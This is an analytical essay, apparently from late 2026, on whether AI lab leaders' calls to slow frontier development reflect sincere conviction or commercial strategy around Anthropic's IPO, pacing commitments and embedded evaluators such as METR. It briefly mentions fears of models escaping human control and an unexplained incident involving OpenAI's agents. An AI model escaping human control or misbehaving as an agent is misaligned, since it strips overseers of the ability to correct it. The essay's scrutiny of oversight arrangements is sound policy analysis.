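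Employees' fears also suggest that something had changed. Shortly before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Paddo adds that Anthropic's alignment lead put the chance of extinction this decade above 10%. These people know the models better than outsiders do, and many probably own shares that would lose value if their company couldn't sell its products. But many joined Anthropic because they already worried about AI, so their alarm isn't an independent measure of the danger.

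Outsiders could check one of the new abilities. On the day of his second essay, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. Cryptographers formed an emergency group to examine the attack. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the group found that the attack did not break the American standards, but expected it to improve. The attack is good evidence of what the models can do, but not of whether they would escape human control.

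A sincere leader had stronger reasons for alarm in September than in the spring. Of these reasons, the claim that AI was speeding up its own development is the hardest to check, because much of the evidence comes from the labs' descriptions of their own research. It is also attractive to a company about to sell shares, since it implies that much better products are coming soon.

### What the companies stood to gain

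The Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain from their warnings, and suggested that part of the answer was the midterm elections and the money that labs and their investors could make from going public. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the agency that the companies seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Coxon had wanted a pause in development, but in the agency's account the companies treated his resignation as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital.

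Anthropic had by far the most money at stake. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, so a 10% lower price would have raised about $8.1 billion less. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), which put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gave a much lower valuation at nearly the same closing price, probably because the two figures include different sets of shares.

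The first-day gain shows that a chief executive could call publicly for a slowdown two months before the largest share sale in history and still complete the sale. As with the rise in Anthropic's valuation after the Mythos warning, the gain doesn't show that the calls helped.

A moderate slowdown also looked better for the labs than some of the alternatives. On September 9, the day after Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Amodei's plan three days later would have let training continue. If the public was going to demand some limit, a lab had good reason to suggest one it could accept.

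Slowing everybody down could help the company in front. Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei published his first essay. Suppose the best model earns its maker an extra $1 billion a month, and the nearest competitor needs three months to catch up. If every lab works at half speed, catching up takes six months, and the leader earns an extra $6 billion instead of $3 billion. But the leader's own next model also arrives later, so the leader gains overall only if staying ahead longer is worth more than improving sooner.

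The labs that were behind could save money too. If two companies that each spend $20 billion a year on training both cut that by a quarter, each saves $5 billion without losing ground to the other. Such agreements between competitors can break antitrust law, which may be why Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would let American labs do the safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. If he is right, Altman, Hassabis and Musk gave up very little by agreeing with him.

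### What the companies gave up

The companies did more than make speeches, but they described most of their sacrifices themselves.

| Cost or risk | Source of the information | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | Amodei | Only the company's word |
| Anthropic pushed back its schedule for releasing frontier models | Amodei | Partial, since Axios had reported employees' concerns about releases |
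| Anthropic will wait 14 days before using some new models for capabilities research | Amodei | Too early |
| OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models | A company spokesperson | Only the company's word |
| Both companies admitted embedded evaluators | The companies | Good, because they named the evaluators, who can publish reports |
| OpenAI put off its listing | Altman and press reports | The delay is clear, but the reason is disputed |
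| Officials turned against the warnings | Trump, Sacks and officials who spoke to Axios | Good, because the critics spoke for themselves |

The most striking sacrifice is Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic moved the start from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had forced the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

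A company can delay training for other reasons, such as a shortage of chips, and then describe the delay as caution. Amodei also announced the delay eleven days after the share sale, when it could no longer affect the offer price. He wrote that Anthropic had decided "recently", so the decision may have come before or after the sale. Roger Dearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, argued that the delay was only one of several costly steps, and that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Moving them would also be expensive, and just as hard for outsiders to measure.

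The new waiting period is a smaller sacrifice. Lotz reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's promised wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the one he would require of everyone. The difference is understandable, since a lab that waited three months alone might lose its lead to one that didn't wait at all. But the longer wait therefore depends on a law that may never pass. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, made a similar point about the first essay. Its limits relied on the whole industry coordinating, which she took as an admission that safety worries conflict with commercial and geopolitical competition.

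Embedded evaluators are better evidence because the companies gave them some freedom to publish unfavorable findings. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access like that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

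OpenAI's postponed listing looks at first like a sacrifice. The company filed confidentially for an IPO in June, but in September Altman told *Fortune* that "given everything happening with safety", going public then would be ill-advised. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that he ruled out a listing in 2026.

But OpenAI had been considering a delay for a different reason. In late June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. By December 1, the company expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had also cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation it wanted from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because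 investors showed less interest than it had hoped. Safety may have been one of Altman's reasons, but the delay suited OpenAI's finances both before and after he gave that reason.

Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of sincere concern than most of what the executives did. He gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable start-ups about ten weeks before its listing, though he may have kept any shares he had already earned. He said his fears were not a "marketing stunt", and it's hard to see how he would have gained commercially from voicing them. His resignation suggests that some people inside the labs sincerely hold these fears, but not that their chief executives act on them, since he complained about their failure to do so.

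### Karpf's case against Amodei

Dave Karpf, who also criticized Anthropic's $30 trillion market estimate, wrote the fullest attack on the September essay. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm from AI more likely, and believed Amodei was sincere. But he argued that the head of the leading company shouldn't decide how to restrain the industry. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter summarizing the argument, Karpf (2026) wrote that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned".

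Karpf thought that Amodei's proposals all benefited Anthropic, and that the company would revise them whenever they got in its way. In his view, Amodei was asking governments to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already did, which gave it an advantage over competitors that didn't. Karpf preferred that governments use the powers they already had. He cited Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who thought the agency could be much more aggressive in holding the industry liable for harm.

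Karpf was especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf answered that those supervisors work because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators at an AI lab. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so he argued that evaluators earning a fifth of that would eventually apply to join the company they were checking. If Anthropic's funders paid them as much as its own staff, they would depend on the people they were supposed to judge. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

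He also quoted SE Gyges, who argued that METR isn't meaningfully independent, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Anthropic addressed part of this criticism in the October agreement by giving up any veto over METR's reports. But Anthropic can still take away METR's authority, because the arrangement is voluntary and the company can end it when it wants. A critical report also has no legal consequence by itself.

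Karpf's prediction that Anthropic would revise inconvenient commitments has some support. The company had already removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks of its models, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). The bill it circulated in October was also weaker than its public proposals. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Because the company removed its earlier pledge, readers have less reason to rely on this one.

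Karpf was less fair in describing the plan as industry self-regulation. Amodei's first essay already called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies. His second asked for binding legislation, because "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". The power to block training or a release would restrict Anthropic as much as anyone. Karpf wrote before the second essay appeared, but such a law would answer much of his objection about enforcement.

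Karpf's simplest argument is that Amodei was very worried about the race, but not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. The company will probably spend much of the $81.3 billion on chips and data centers, which will make it easier to race. The listing also adds shareholders who want growth, although the founders kept a narrow majority of the votes.

Amodei could reply that a lab needs capital to stay in front, where he thinks his Race to the Top works best. Karpf's test is also not very reliable, because it would make Altman, who delayed his company's listing and cited safety, look more sincere than Amodei, and Karpf believes the opposite.

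The companies answered critics mostly by pointing to their record. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported well-considered regulation even when this drew accusations of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Associated Press that people want to know AI is being developed safely, and this "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Neither reply addresses the complaint that the companies are choosing their own inspectors.

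Mowshowitz, who worries about catastrophe more than most critics, had a different complaint about the second essay in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He was frustrated that Amodei opens with AI's great potential and asserts more than he argues that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. The same opening might reassure an investor.

### Washington's response

President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. Sacks objected that fixed costs would hurt small companies, and also blamed the calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Maria Curi of Axios reported on October 24, in *Washington's message to AI execs: Please shut up*, that officials thought the executives' warnings had become a liability.

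The administration had its own interests. AI had been a major driver of American economic growth, and Trump had made deals that tied the economy more closely to the success of Silicon Valley companies. A frightened public might oppose data centers or vote for candidates who wanted strict rules. The tests for executives apply equally to politicians, and Trump's interest in reassuring the public was at least as strong as Amodei's in alarming it.

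His government also took the danger more seriously than the word "hoax" suggests. It hosted the September accord, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation was already evaluating some of the labs' models. Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought the whole subject was a Chinese trick.

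The hostility was a real risk for the labs, especially Anthropic, which had already lost government business that year and was fighting the supply-chain designation in court. Publishing the first essay took more political courage than publishing the second, because the risk shrank over the autumn. In September nobody knew who would win the midterms. By November 30 Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, and a company that had annoyed the White House could hope for friendlier lawmakers in January.

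### How the explanations score

The table applies the four tests from the beginning to the events of autumn 2026.

| Test | Strategy | Conviction | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests change, evidence does not (Anthropic's listing) | Partly fits: Amodei's requests became firmer after the sale and the election | Fits: he stressed the same danger before and after | Partly fits: the next Congress was more interested in regulation |
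| Business models differ | Fits only if all the labs gain from a slower race | Fits: leaders with different sources of income reacted to the same incidents | Partly fits: they all faced the same worried public |
| Audiences differ | Partly fits: OpenAI discussed growth with investors and danger with the public | Fits Amodei fairly well: he kept warning a hostile White House | Fits worried voters and employees, but not the White House |
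| Costly acts | Fits: the strictest limits would bind competitors too | Partly fits: Anthropic accepted some costs but kept its listing | Partly fits: several promises came soon after Coxon's posts |

Conviction best explains why Amodei emphasized loss of control. He had been writing about it for years, the summer's incidents gave him new evidence, and he kept emphasizing it after Anthropic had secured its funding. Strategy better explains the remedies and their timing. Anthropic proposed a weak bill in private, promised a short waiting period on its own, and left the longer one to a law that would apply to every company.

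Altman's motive is harder to judge. In May 2025 he told senators that a heavy-handed approval process would be disastrous, and in September 2026 he agreed within hours that the industry needed to slow down. The incident at Hugging Face involved OpenAI's agents, which would be a good reason to reconsider. Public opinion and his main competitor's position had also shifted. In the same week, OpenAI's finance chief told a Goldman Sachs conference that revenue from business customers had grown 32% in a month, and the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for banks. Adapting to the audience explains what Altman and OpenAI said and did that week at least as well as a change of mind does.

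The listing is a poor version of the first test because the evidence also changed. Between the two essays, employees' fears about unreleased models became public and Anthropic found its attack on encryption. Amodei's firmer proposals in November could be a response to either of these, to the election, or to the end of the share sale.

Agreement among the companies is also weak evidence of their leaders' motives. Leaders who earn their money in different ways might agree because they all see the same danger, or because they would all like to spend less on racing one another. An offer to slow down only if everyone else does is similarly ambiguous, because an executive could make it whether or not they believed in the danger.

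Anthropic's employees make it almost impossible to tell whether the company is acting from conviction or strategy. Coxon's posts made it urgent for both OpenAI and Anthropic to show their staff that they were listening, though the posts didn't start the whole debate. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, and Anthropic had said before Coxon resigned that it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. If Amodei shared his employees' fears, he had a moral reason to act on them, but he had to keep the people who build his models either way.

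Anthropic's delay should become easier to check in January, when the company expects to begin the postponed training. Amodei has said it will wait longer if its security and alignment aren't good enough. METR's staff inside the company may be able to tell the public whether they were good enough.
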